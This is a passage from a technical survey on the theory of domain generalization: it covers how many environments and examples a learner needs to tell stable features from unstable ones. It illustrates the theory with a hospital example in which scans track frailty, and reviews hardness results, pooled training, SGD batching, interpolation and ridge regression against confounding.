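The formula also requires the environments to vary in every unstable direction, by an amount comparable to γ even in the direction that varies least. With 16 unstable dimensions, this takes at least 17 environments, so the theorem covers doubling from 20 to 40 but not from 4 to 8. Zhou and colleagues also assume, without proving it, that the strength of the evidence against a slightly wrong subspace is proportional to the square of its distance from the right one.

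The count of 64 includes only the numbers that describe the stable subspace. Each environment has 16 factors of its own, which the proof of the upper bound does not treat as unknown. The figure of 9 therefore applies, at best, to a learner that already knows how each environment distorts the features.

In practice nobody knows γ, so Zhou and colleagues suggest a substitute that needs only correlations. For each feature, one estimates the correlation with the label in every environment and subtracts the lowest from the highest. The substitute is the median of these differences. If the median is small, they recommend collecting data from more varied environments before collecting more from similar ones. In a lay summary for the conference where the paper appeared, they advise practitioners to make this check before blaming an algorithm.

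The substitute can mislead in small samples, because measured correlations vary between environments by chance. With 100 examples in each of 20 environments, a feature uncorrelated with the label in every environment would still show a range of about 0.37 on average. An analyst could compare the observed range with the range after shuffling the environment labels.

### Tests on simulated data

Zhou and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated data with 4 environments and 20 features, 4 of them stable. The learner had to pick the 4 stable features, and its accuracy was the share of its picks that were stable. When γ rose from 0.1 to 0.6, accuracy rose from 0.20 to 1.0. Picking 4 features at random would give 0.20 on average, so the learner did no better than chance at γ = 0.1.

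Other changes had smaller effects. Accuracy rose from 0.70 to 1.0 when the sample grew from 200 to 2,000, from 0.73 to 1.0 when the number of stable features fell from 8 to 3, and from 0.75 to 0.93 when the label's signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1 to 10. These gains are not a fair comparison of the causes, because by the formula raising γ sixfold has the same effect as using 36 times as many examples, and the sample in this test grew only tenfold.

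The tests illustrate the theorem but don't test it, because the differences among four environments span at most 3 independent directions and the theorem requires all 16. The learner could still succeed because it chose among individual features rather than all possible mixtures of them, so it only had to detect that each unstable feature varied between environments.

Choosing individual features is a much easier statistical problem. One screening method estimates each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and discards the features whose correlation varies most. Zhou and colleagues show that, with d features and E environments, it works once the number of examples per environment exceeds a constant times log(dE)/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the correlation ranges of the stable and unstable features. With 4 environments, going from 20 features to 2,000 roughly doubles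 the number of examples needed, while k(d − k) with k = 4 grows 125-fold. But the method needs the stable features' correlations to stay nearly constant, so a wider mix of cases at one hospital could again lead a learner to discard severity.

More thorough searches also did better in the simulations. Zhou and colleagues included unstable features whose statistics partly resemble those of stable ones, and compared fast methods with an exhaustive search over all sets of 4 features. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as the exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. On a fixed dataset, accuracy improved steadily from screening to a greedy search, which adds one feature at a time, then to a beam search, which keeps several candidate sets, and finally to the exhaustive search.

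There are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20, so a computer can try them all. With 200 features, 40 of them stable, there are about 2 × 10⁴² ways, so an exhaustive search is impossible.

### When searching takes too long

Zhou and colleagues argue that, for some datasets, no polynomial-time method works with as little data as the exhaustive search needs. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

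Zhou and colleagues start with a prediction problem that has no environments. Each example has a list of numbers Z and a label Y, and Y depends on Z only through one weighted sum vᵀZ. Most of the weights in v are zero, and the learner isn't told which ones are nonzero. They assume that a program can generate such examples without knowing v, that an exhaustive search can find v from a moderate number of them, and that no fast method can find even a rough approximation of v.

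The next step turns this into a problem with environments. They run the generator separately for each environment and attach one more feature to every example,

W = μY + noise,

where μ differs between environments. W is the unstable feature, and the weighted sum vᵀZ is the stable one. Two environments are enough, and the difference between their values of μ can be large, so γ need not be small.

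If the assumption is true, no fast method can recover the stable direction from these data. Anyone with such a method could solve the original problem by generating examples, computing W from Y and some random noise, running the method and deleting the entry for W from its answer. The remaining entries would be close to v, which contradicts the assumption.

An exhaustive search can still solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues score each direction by how well it predicts the label, minus a penalty if its covariance with the label differs between environments. The stable direction has the highest score, and a moderate number of examples is enough to find it. The score must include prediction because the distribution of Z and Y is the same in every environment, so any weighted sum of Z avoids the penalty, even one that doesn't predict the label.

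This also limits what the theorem shows about confounding. A learner can easily detect W by comparing its covariance with Y in two environments, so all the difficulty is in finding v, which would be just as hard in a single environment with no unstable feature. The theorem therefore shows that recovering a stable feature can be hard even when the environments differ a lot, but it doesn't show that the difficulty comes from separating stable features from unstable ones.

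The assumption is unproven. It is motivated by the planted clique problem, in which someone connects every pair of points within a small hidden group in a random network, and others must find the group. Researchers believe that no fast method can do this when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points in the network. They have derived from this belief that some related statistical problems are also hard, but those problems have a list of outcomes, while the problem Zhou and colleagues study has a single label. Reducing the list to one label can make the problem easy. For instance, if the covariance between Z and Y is proportional to v, a learner can estimate v by averaging the product of Y and each entry of Z. Zhou and colleagues say that they assume their starting problem is hard.

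Gu and colleagues prove that comparing environments can be computationally hard even with unlimited data. They give the learner the exact covariances of all features and the label in two environments, and ask whether any set of features has regression coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge class of problems, including many that people have tried to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, which is the more familiar conjecture P ≠ NP.

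The proof translates logic puzzles called 3SAT problems into regression problems. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. The three variables in a clause can be set in eight ways, seven of which make the clause hold. Gu and colleagues create a feature for each of these seven settings in every clause, then add one extra feature. A puzzle with 100 clauses therefore becomes a regression problem with 701 features.

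In the first environment, the features are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1, whichever features the regression includes. A stable set must therefore also have coefficients of 1 in the second environment, where features that stand for contradictory choices are correlated and including two of them moves the coefficients away from 1. The covariances with the label and with the extra feature are set so that all the coefficients equal 1 only if the set contains the extra feature and exactly one choice for each clause, with no contradictions. Each stable set corresponds to one solution of the puzzle, so finding out whether a stable set exists is as hard as solving the puzzle.

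Here it is easy to run the regression for any given set of features, but hard to find a set on which two environments agree. More data cannot help, because the covariances are already exact. Gu and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard even when every unstable set gives clearly different predictions in the two environments, and also when the data identify a single right answer. Even approximate answers are hard to find if the allowed error is small relative to the number of features. But the result concerns the worst case. Datasets built from logic puzzles are unlikely to resemble hospital records, and a fast method could still succeed on most real data.

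Gu and colleagues describe one easy case. If the stable features are uncorrelated with each other in every environment, a learner can regress the label on each feature separately and discard those whose coefficient changes between environments. This takes one regression per feature and environment instead of a search over sets of features. The environments still have to expose every misleading feature, as they must even with unlimited data.

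They also turn the screening into a gradual penalty. Their estimator minimises the pooled error plus a penalty on each coefficient, which is larger for features whose separate regressions disagree more between environments. With no penalty, the result is the pooled model. As the penalty's overall weight grows, the unstable coefficients shrink and eventually reach zero. If there is a single unstable feature, its coefficient reaches zero when the weight equals the confounding strength, which they define as an average covariance, divided by the spread, measured here as the variation in the feature's separate predictions.

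In the scan example, with the scans scaled to variance 1 in the pooled data, the critical weight is 9.5 for the hospitals with c = 1 and c = 2. For c = 2 and c = −0.5 it is 0.75, because the average tie is weaker and the variation is much larger. For c = 2 and c = 0.5 no weight is large enough, because the two coefficients are equal. An intermediate weight keeps part of the scans' coefficient, which may suit a hospital chain that expects its doctors to behave much as before.

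Looking at one feature at a time can fail when the stable features are correlated with each other. The estimator can then compare regressions on larger sets of features, up to a size the user chooses. Larger sets let it handle more complicated data but take more time, and with no size limit the search is exhaustive again.

### Environments as random draws

Many users want a model whose error will be acceptable in a new environment, such as another hospital, and don't need to know which features are stable. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat the training environments as random draws from a large population and ask how many a learner needs for this more modest goal. They assume that some classifier in the class under consideration does acceptably well in all the environments, but assume nothing else about how the environments relate to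 each other.

Pooled training can fail even here. In an example by Dwork and colleagues, one classifier has an error of 30% in every environment, and another has no error in half of the environments and 50% in the rest. Pooled training selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%, although it does no better than chance in half of the environments. Their method selects the classifier whose error in its worst training environment is lowest.

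The number of environments this method needs depends on the domain shattering dimension, D. Its definition uses an error threshold τ, such as 30%, and a margin α, such as 5 percentage points. A group of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, some classifier has an error below τ − α in every environment in one part and above τ in every environment in the other. D is the size of the largest group that the available classifiers can shatter.

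A classifier might have to predict which patients will stay long in two hospitals, one where frail patients get many scans and one where they get few. A rule that predicts a long stay from many scans might have an error of 20% in the first hospital and 40% in the second, and the opposite rule would have 40% in the first and 20% in the second. A rule based on severity might have an error of 24% in both, and a rule that ignores the patient 50% in both. These four rules produce every combination of success and failure, so they shatter the two hospitals. A rule's success in one hospital is then no evidence that it will succeed in the other.

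With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the population's environments in which the selected classifier exceeds the threshold τ is at most a constant times

(D·log²E + log(1/δ))/E.

Halving the share of bad environments therefore takes somewhat more than twice as many training environments. Dwork and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general, although their lower bound uses a slightly stricter error threshold and may require adding a few environments to the population. D is at most a constant times V·log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. For linear rules with 20 features and an intercept, V is 21.

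Spread has the opposite effect here to the one it has in Zhou and colleagues' formula. If every classifier has nearly the same error in all environments, D is at most 1, and very few environments are enough. A learner could then not tell stable from unstable features, but data from one of a thousand hospitals with c = 1 would be enough to train a good model for the rest.

The worst-case method therefore doesn't necessarily find the stable rule. Dwork and colleagues note that it also works for numerical labels, so it applies to the scan example. With training hospitals at c = 1 and c = 2, it gives the scans a weight of 0.5, slightly more than the 0.43 of pooled training. Its error beyond e is at most 0.5 at any hospital with c between 1 and 2, half that of the x-only model. At c = −1, however, its error is 2.5, even higher than the pooled model's 2.22. With training hospitals at c = 2 and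 c = −0.5, the method does arrive at the stable rule. It gives the scans no weight, because any weight would increase the error at one of the two hospitals.

Some versions of the goal cannot be achieved without further assumptions. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, study models that may output several labels, such as two possible diagnoses. A model succeeds in an environment if, for each true label, its output includes that label in a large enough share of cases, say 90%. For linear models with two or more features, they construct arbitrarily large groups of environments that the models can shatter, so no number of training environments ensures that a model that succeeds in training will also succeed in new environments. Their definition has no margin between success and failure, and the bound of Dwork and colleagues likewise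 grows without limit as the margin α shrinks to zero.

Tsibulsky and colleagues obtain a finite number by restricting the environments. They assume that the features are normally distributed given the label, and that each label's covariance matrix has the same shape in all environments, though its scale may change. If a linear model then succeeds in every training environment, it also succeeds in all but a share ε of the population, provided that the number of training environments is of the order of

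L²(d + log(L/δ))/ε²,

where L is the number of labels. For 2 labels, 20 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9,500 before the unknown constant. The environments may differ in many ways under these assumptions, and the guarantee covers every linear model that succeeds in training, including ones that rely on unstable features. Few datasets have thousands of environments, so the result is more useful for showing what kind of assumption helps than for setting a target.

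### How many examples from each environment

A worst-case method has to estimate the error in every training environment accurately, because one bad estimate can change its choice. Dwork and colleagues show that a number of examples per environment proportional to

(V + log(E/δ))/a²

is enough to estimate all the errors to within a. This number grows with E, since more environments mean more chances for an unlucky sample, but it grows slowly. With V = 21 and δ = 0.05, going from 10 environments to 1,000 raises it by about 17%. Tsibulsky and colleagues find the same pattern for their models.

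Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, reaches a different conclusion for the average over environments. Zheng compares the training error of the pooled model with that of the best classifier for each environment and asks how many examples keep the average excess below ε. The result has the form

A/E + B,

so the requirement per environment falls as environments are added, but never below the floor B. For bounded errors, A is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε². B is proportional to V/ε and is larger when the labels are noisier.

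In Zheng's numerical illustration with ε = 0.1, A is 921 and B is 50. However, the formula drops a positive term from the solution of the underlying bound, and the full solution requires considerably more examples when the number of environments is moderate. The table compares the formula with the full solution.

| Environments | Simplified formula | Full solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 142 | 275 |
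| 20 | 96 | 178 |
| 100 | 59 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 61 |

Both columns approach 50, but the proof does not show that this floor exists. The floor comes from an upper bound on the error, which can show that a number of examples is enough but not that it is necessary. Zheng gives no matching lower bound and no experiments.

The proof of the upper bound also has a gap. It assumes that the pooled model's average training error is no higher than that of separate models fitted to each environment. This is generally false if the environments have different best classifiers, which Zheng explicitly allows. Suppose that a yes-or-no feature always agrees with the label in one environment and never does in another. Each environment has a perfect classifier, but if the labels are equally frequent, any classifier used for both is wrong on half of the examples on average, however much data there is. But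 if one classifier is the best in every environment, the pooled model's training error can't exceed that classifier's, by the definition of pooled training. The excess that Zheng bounds is then never positive, even with one example per environment, so no floor follows.

Another theorem in the same paper has no floor. For any fixed classifier, the gap between its average training error and its average true error in the same environments shrinks with the square root of the total number of examples, however they are divided among environments. Zheng considers this theorem of little practical use because it would allow a single example per environment. But one patient from each of 10,000 hospitals is a good sample for estimating a model's average error.

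If the environments are random draws and each contributes only one example, the environment labels add no information, and the data are equivalent to a mixture without environment labels. Lin and colleagues proved that a learner cannot identify the stable features from such a mixture without further information or assumptions. To recover them, a learner therefore needs at least two examples from some environments, and in practice enough to see how a feature relates to the label there. The formula for n* does not include this minimum. At γ = 0.6 and 200 environments, it gives 0.9 examples per environment before the constant is applied, which is possible only because the proof does not count each environment's own factors among the unknowns.

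## Theory of ordinary training on pooled environments

Pooled training ignores environment labels, but adding environments can still change the model. In the scan example, new hospitals change the model only by changing the average covariance between scans and length of stay or the average variance of the scans.

### Adding hospitals

Suppose that the doctors' reaction c varies over a large population of hospitals with mean m and variance v, and that every training hospital supplies equally many patients. As the number of hospitals grows, the average covariance approaches m and the average variance of the scans approaches m² + v + 1. The pooled coefficient of s therefore approaches

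m/(m² + v + 1).

Here m represents the confounding strength and v the spread.

| m | v | Pooled coefficient of s | Training error beyond e | Error beyond e at c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Spread lowers the coefficient because it makes the scans more variable without increasing their average covariance with the length of stay. But adding hospitals from the same population doesn't increase v. It only brings the coefficient closer to its limit, so with m = 1 and v = 4, the scans would still get a weight of about 0.17 in a chain with a thousand hospitals.

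If m = 0, frail patients get extra scans at some hospitals and fewer at others, and these two practices cancel on average, though not exactly in any particular set of hospitals. With v = 1, the average of c over K hospitals is typically about 1/√K, which makes the coefficient about 1/(2√K), or 0.25 with 4 hospitals and 0.05 with 100. Adding environments removes the unstable feature only if its correlations with the label cancel on average.

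The same is true of linear regression with any number of features. *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) writes the coefficients in one environment as the stable coefficients plus a bias. The bias is the inverse of the features' covariance matrix times their covariance with the noise in the label. Pooling averages both covariances across environments before computing the bias, so the bias disappears only if every feature's covariance with the noise averages to zero.

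We have no general reason to expect the average tie between frailty and scanning to be zero. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) studies populations that differ through many small random changes instead of a few large ones. Random changes may well cancel, but the average tie remains, and it is zero only if doctors on the whole are no more or less likely to scan frail patients than others.

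At new hospitals from the same population, a pooled model that uses the scans still has the lowest average error of any linear model. With m = 1, v = 4 and normally distributed c, it beats the x-only model at about 68% of new hospitals. At the others, it can do much worse than the x-only model, with an error of 2.28 at c = −3.

### Many unstable features

Cancellation takes more environments when there are many unstable features. Suppose each hospital records 100 unstable features. Each one equals U or −U plus its own noise of variance 1, and the signs vary at random between hospitals. Each feature's correlation with U then averages to zero over the population of hospitals.

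With ten training hospitals whose patterns of signs are uncorrelated, pooled training gives each unstable feature a coefficient of only about 0.03. But the 100 features together can be used to predict most of U, and the training error beyond e falls to 0.09. The error is 1.08 at a hospital with an unrelated pattern of signs, slightly worse than without these features, and 3.73 at a hospital whose signs are the reverse of those at one of the ten. With 1,000 training hospitals, using the unstable features could remove only about 5% of the excess error, so pooled training would rely on them much less.

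Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove a related result for classification when there are no more environments than unstable dimensions. If a linear classifier is accurate enough in every training environment, it is wrong on at least half of the examples in any environment where the unstable features' means are reversed. The stable features alone cannot provide the required accuracy, so the unstable features must contribute at least as much to the classifier's score as the stable ones. Reversing their means therefore cancels or outweighs the stable features' contribution.

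The theorem assumes that pooled training reaches this training accuracy but does not prove it. The assumption is reasonable if there are many more unstable dimensions than stable ones, because the stable features then provide little accuracy and the threshold is only slightly above 50%.

### Training on one environment at a time

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters after each small batch of examples. When the data are shuffled, each batch mixes environments. Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, prove that SGD can discard an unstable signal without an invariance penalty if each batch instead comes from a single environment and the updates are large.

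The setting is matrix sensing, where a learner reconstructs a hidden matrix from known weighted sums of its entries. In each environment, the hidden matrix is a stable part plus an unstable part whose strength varies between environments. The learner represents its estimate as UUᵀ, a matrix U multiplied by its own transpose, and starts with U close to zero. A two-layer neural network that squares its hidden units has the same form.

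A training step multiplies the signals in U instead of adding to them, because the estimate is a product. While the unstable signal is small, a step of size η multiplies it by about 1 + ηa, where a is the signal's strength in the environment that supplied the batch.

Suppose that a is 5 in half of the environments and −4 in the other half, so its mean is 0.5, and that η = 0.1. A batch that mixes all environments multiplies the signal by 1.05. After 100 such steps it is about 131 times as large, unless it reaches its limit first. A batch from a single environment multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.6. One step of each kind multiplies it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 such pairs the signal has shrunk to about 0.5% of its initial size. A stable signal of strength 1 grows by a factor of 1.1 per step with either kind of batch.

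Whether the unstable signal grows also depends on the step size. With η = 0.01, the two factors are 1.05 and 0.96, and their product is 1.008, so the signal grows. When steps are small, the environments average out almost as they do in a mixed batch.

The theorem requires the variance of the unstable signal's strength to be large relative to its mean. With the stable signal's strength set to 1, let M₁ be an upper bound on the absolute strength of the unstable signal in any environment, and M₂ a lower bound on

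variance/(1 + |mean|).

The proof holds for step sizes between 24/M₂ and 1/(64M₁). Such a step size exists only if M₂ is more than 1,536 times M₁. Since the variance can't exceed M₁², M₁ and the standard deviation must then both be greater than 1,536 × (1 + |mean|). If the unstable signal is on average as strong as the stable one, its standard deviation must be more than 3,072 times that strength. Real environments are very unlikely to differ this much.

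Far less variation was enough in the simulations. Xu and colleagues used one stable signal of strength 1 and one unstable signal of strength 1 − M or 1 + M, and took steps of size 0.05. The unstable signal disappeared from the learned solution once M reached about 5, where the signal's standard deviation is 5 times its mean. In a separate simulation, a model trained on pooled batches learned both kinds of signal, as the theory predicts.

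Near this transition, the result probably depends on when training stops. At M = 5, the two factors are 1.3 and 0.8, so the unstable signal grows by about 2% per step while the stable one grows by 5%. Starting from 0.001, the stable signal reaches full size after roughly 140 steps, when the unstable one is still about 0.016. With much longer training, the unstable signal would catch up.

The proof also assumes that the stable and unstable signals are almost perpendicular and that the unstable signals keep nearly the same directions in every environment. The multiplicative updates are essential too. If a learner fits the scan example directly as a linear model, a batch from one hospital changes the weight b on the scans by η(c − b(c² + 1)). With hospitals in random order and any step size that keeps training stable, b fluctuates around the pooled coefficient m/(m² + v + 1), so one-environment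 batches give no protection on average.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes a similar benefit of large steps in another model, where each update involves a new nuisance direction but the same shared signal.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, compared mixed and separate batches in small neural networks. In most of their data, a variable A influenced a variable B, so features of B helped to predict A. In the rest, they set B independently of A. When A was easy to predict from its own features and the two kinds of data never shared a batch, 1% of independent data was enough to prevent any loss of accuracy. With mixed batches, a small loss appeared when the share of independent data fell to about 1%. But the separate-batch scheme also resampled the data, which may have given the rare examples more weight, so the experiment doesn't isolate the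 effect that Xu and colleagues describe.

### Which features pooled training learns

A model that relies on an unstable feature may still have learned the stable one. In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analyse a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs contain a stable feature, an unstable feature and noise. Their simulation uses the same rates as the first digit and colour example. The stable feature agrees with the label 75% of the time, and the unstable feature agrees 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other.

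At the start of training, each feature's weight grows in proportion to its average correlation with the label, which is 0.5 for the stable feature and 0.7 for the unstable one. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove, for a version of the network without nonlinear activations, that both weights keep growing and that the unstable one grows more at every step. Without noise, the best weights would be the log-odds that each feature agrees with the label, which are 1.10 for the stable feature and 1.73 for the unstable one. The model therefore follows the unstable feature when the two disagree.

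Variation in the unstable feature's agreement between environments has no effect here. The pooled data would have exactly the same distribution whether the feature agreed 100% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, or 85% in both. Adding a third environment where it agreed only 10% of the time would reduce its average agreement to 60% and its weight to 0.41, so the model would then follow the stable feature. The weight would reach zero only if the average agreement were 50%.

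The result helps explain why a network can fail in a new environment even though it has learned the features it needs there. Chen, Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers kept the learned features, retrained only the final classifier on data without the misleading correlation, and obtained good out-of-distribution accuracy.

What a network learns depends on more than correlation. An unstable feature may also be easier to learn, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Wang and Wang (2024), in *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, calculate how much the best linear classifier for the pooled data relies on an unstable feature. That reliance depends on how often the feature agrees with the label and on how separable each feature is, meaning the distance between its typical values for the two labels, relative to the noise.

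In one of their examples, the unstable feature agrees with the label on 99.9% of the training data but only half of the test data. Test accuracy is 52.8% when the stable feature has a separability of 2 and the unstable one 5, 82.7% when both have 5, and 97.0% when the stable feature has 5 and the unstable one 2.

Rare counterexamples therefore have a large effect. If both features have a separability of 5, the same model gives these test accuracies:

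| Unstable feature agrees with the label in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 82.7% |
| 99% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 97.9% |
| 50% | 98.7% |

One new environment where the feature is unrelated to the label would be enough to move from the first row to the second, even if it supplied just 1.8% of the pooled data. Further additions help much less. These figures assume unlimited data and the best possible linear classifier, so a network trained on a few counterexamples could do worse.

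### Adding an invariance penalty later

Features learned in pooled training also limit what an invariance penalty can do afterwards. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that their network learns almost nothing if it starts from small random weights and trains with a heavy IRMv1 penalty. The penalty is zero for a network that outputs zero on every example, and a network with very small weights already outputs nearly zero. The theorem holds for any number of environments but does not cover light penalties.

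The penalty is more useful after pooled training has converged. At that point, as with the first two hospitals, larger outputs would reduce the error in one environment and smaller outputs would reduce it in the other. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that the next training step with the penalty strengthens the stable feature and weakens the unstable one. The proof covers only that step, but the trend continued in their simulation.

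In this analysis, the penalty mostly reweights existing features and rarely creates new ones. If pooled training stops before the network has learned a weakly predictive stable feature, adding the penalty later is unlikely to make the network learn it. The proposed remedy, feature augmented training, repeatedly splits the examples into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong. After each split, it trains on the wrong ones to learn new features and uses the right ones to preserve the old features.

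### Fitting the training data perfectly

A model with more parameters than training examples can often fit every label, including the noise. Researchers call this interpolation. Interpolating models can still predict well on new data from the same environments, but Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that interpolation can make it impossible to learn a stable rule.

In the model, each example is its label (+1 or −1) times (μ_c + θμ_s), plus very high-dimensional noise. The vector μ_c is the stable signal, μ_s is the unstable one, and θ measures the association between μ_s and the label. The first of two training environments has θ = 1, and the second has a different value, θ₂. The learner knows which environment each example came from.

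For suitable signal strengths and enough dimensions, any learned linear classifier that fits all the training examples with some margin has, with 99% probability, an error of at least 50% at some θ between −1 and 1. On the same data, a method that doesn't fit every training example can make the worst error over this range as small as desired.

This happens because the noise in each example is almost perpendicular to the noise in every other, so it identifies that example. To fit an example with a margin, the classifier has to include a positive multiple of that example times its label. Each example from the first environment also adds some μ_s to the classifier, and these contributions accumulate.

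A stable classifier would have to cancel the μ_s terms. If θ₂ = 0.5, it could multiply each example by its label, average the results within each environment, and subtract half of the first environment's average from the second's. This leaves half of μ_c and no μ_s. But the classifier would then tend to misclassify the first environment's examples, because subtracting an example makes its own noise count against its correct label.

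Some interpolating classifiers, such as μ_c, are stable, but a learner can't reliably find them because many others fit the training data equally well.

The result does not cover two environments of similar size in which the tie clearly reverses. With 800 examples in the first environment and 100 in the second, θ₂ must be above about −0.04 even for the largest margin in the theorem. If θ₂ is strongly negative, positive multiples of examples from the two environments contain μ_s with opposite signs, so the μ_s terms can cancel. The theorem covers every θ₂ only if the second environment is tiny compared with the first.

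Wald and colleagues avoid interpolation by training in two stages. They first fit a separate classifier to half of the data from each environment, then use the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers. The combination must give examples with the label +1 the same average score in both environments. Because the second stage sets only two weights, it cannot memorise the examples, so the condition limits which combinations it can produce.

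In simulations with θ = 1 and θ = 0, IRMv1 and four other methods beat pooled training when there were few dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, all five began to fit the training data perfectly and their worst-case accuracy approached that of pooled training, while the two-stage method stayed accurate.

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds, a set of water bird and land bird images in which most backgrounds match the type of bird. They compared how often a classifier missed positive examples on each background. A penalty on the difference between the two rates stopped working once the classifier had about 1,000 features and could interpolate. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

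The theorem concerns linear classifiers, and larger networks don't always rely more on the misleading feature. Sreekumar and Boddeti found that larger networks relied on it less when the stable features allowed perfect prediction but were hard to learn. Larger networks relied on it more when the stable features didn't allow perfect prediction and independent data were scarce. In that case, a network can fit all the training labels only by using something other than the stable features.

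### A formal measure of confounding strength

Limiting how closely a model fits its data may therefore reduce the harm from confounding. Research on linear regression makes this precise using a measure of confounding strength that doesn't involve environments. Let β be the vector of the features' causal effects on the label, and let Γ be the bias that hidden confounders add, so that regression with unlimited data gives β + Γ. Janzing and Schölkopf, in *Detecting confounding in multivariate linear models via spectral analysis* (2017), define the structural strength of confounding as

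ζ = ‖Γ‖²/(‖β‖² + ‖Γ‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a vector's squared entries. It is 0 without confounding and 1 if the features have no causal effect at all.

In the scan example, β is (1, 0) and Γ is (0, c/(c² + 1)), so ζ is 0.20 at the hospital with c = 1 and 0.14 at the one with c = 2. The same paper also defines correlative strength, the share of the squared covariance between features and label that is due to confounding. It rises from 0.5 at the first hospital to 0.8 at the second. When doctors react more strongly to frailty, correlative strength therefore rises while ζ falls. ζ also depends on units. Counting scans in tens would multiply their coefficient by ten and raise ζ at c = 1 from 0.20 to 0.96.

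*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) compares confounding with overfitting. In a small sample, the noise in the label correlates with the features by chance, which distorts the coefficients. A hidden confounder also distorts them, by making the noise correlate with the features even in unlimited data. Janzing proves that the two distortions have the same distribution if the confounders influence the features and the label in suitably random ways.

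A standard remedy for overfitting should then also help against confounding. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ‖b‖², where b is the vector of fitted coefficients, so a larger λ shrinks the coefficients more. People usually choose λ by checking predictions on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same confounding. Janzing instead estimates ζ and chooses λ so that b has the length that ζ implies for β.

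Estimating ζ from a single environment requires strong assumptions. *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models* (2018) assumes that the causal effects and the confounders' effects are independent and have no preferred direction. Confounding then tends to distort the coefficients most in directions where the features vary little, so coefficients concentrated in those directions indicate a large ζ. *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues, 2022) shows that the estimate generally remains wrong even in very large datasets if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, and derives a correction. Janzing asks readers not to quote the result about regularisation without stating its strong assumptions.

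Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, work out the best λ for predicting what happens when someone sets the features independently of the confounders. They assume uncorrelated features with variance 1 and use a slightly different measure, which equals ζ when β and Γ are perpendicular. If examples far outnumber features, the best value is

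λ = ζ/(1 − ζ).

With such features, ridge regression divides every coefficient by 1 + λ. β + Γ is closest to β when multiplied by 1 − ζ, so the best λ satisfies 1/(1 + λ) = 1 − ζ, which gives λ = ζ/(1 − ζ). This is 0.25 for ζ = 0.2 and 9 for ζ = 0.9. For predictions in the training environment, the best λ would be close to zero, because there is little overfitting to correct.

Vankadara and colleagues prove that the best λ also increases with their measure when there are many features relative to examples. Whenever the measure is positive, the best causal model needs more regularisation than the best model for ordinary prediction, and interpolation is never optimal. When the measure is above 0.5, an interpolating model predicts the effects of setting the features less accurately than a model that ignores the features.

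Ridge regression reduces the damage in the scan example but doesn't remove it. At c = 1, with the scans scaled to variance 1, ζ is 1/3 and the best λ is 0.5. The weight on the scans, in their original units, falls from 0.5 to 0.33. But the weight on severity also falls, from its correct value of 1 to 0.67, because the penalty shrinks both coefficients, not just the one the confounder has distorted. At a hospital with c = −1, this model's error beyond e is 2.0, compared with 2.5 without the penalty and 1 for the x-only model.

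## Theory when the hidden cause itself shifts

So far, the hospitals in the scan example have differed only in how their doctors react to frailty. Their patients have been equally frail on average, which is why severity alone gave a stable prediction. But one hospital may serve a retirement town and another a university campus. Patients with the same severity would then have different expected stays at the two hospitals, even though frailty prolongs a stay by the same amount at both.

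### Averaging over the hidden cause

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse this problem by averaging over the unobserved cause. For severity x, frailty U and hospital k,

Pₖ(Y | x) = ∫ P(Y | x, U) Pₖ(U | x) dU.

The first factor describes how severity and frailty determine the stay and is the same in every hospital. The second is the distribution of frailty among patients of severity x. If this distribution differs between hospitals, the relation between severity and stay generally differs too.

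In the scan example, the expected stay is x plus the average frailty of patients with severity x. If average frailty is μₖ at hospital k, the expected stay is x + μₖ. If severe cases also tend to be frailer, by rₖ per unit of severity, the slope becomes 1 + rₖ. No single rule based on severity would then fit every hospital.

Adding the scans reduces this instability. With c = 1 everywhere and normally distributed variables, the expected stay given both features is x + (s + μₖ)/2, so half the shift remains. If the scans reflected frailty without random variation, the expected stay would be x + s at every hospital, and the only stable rule would include the scans.

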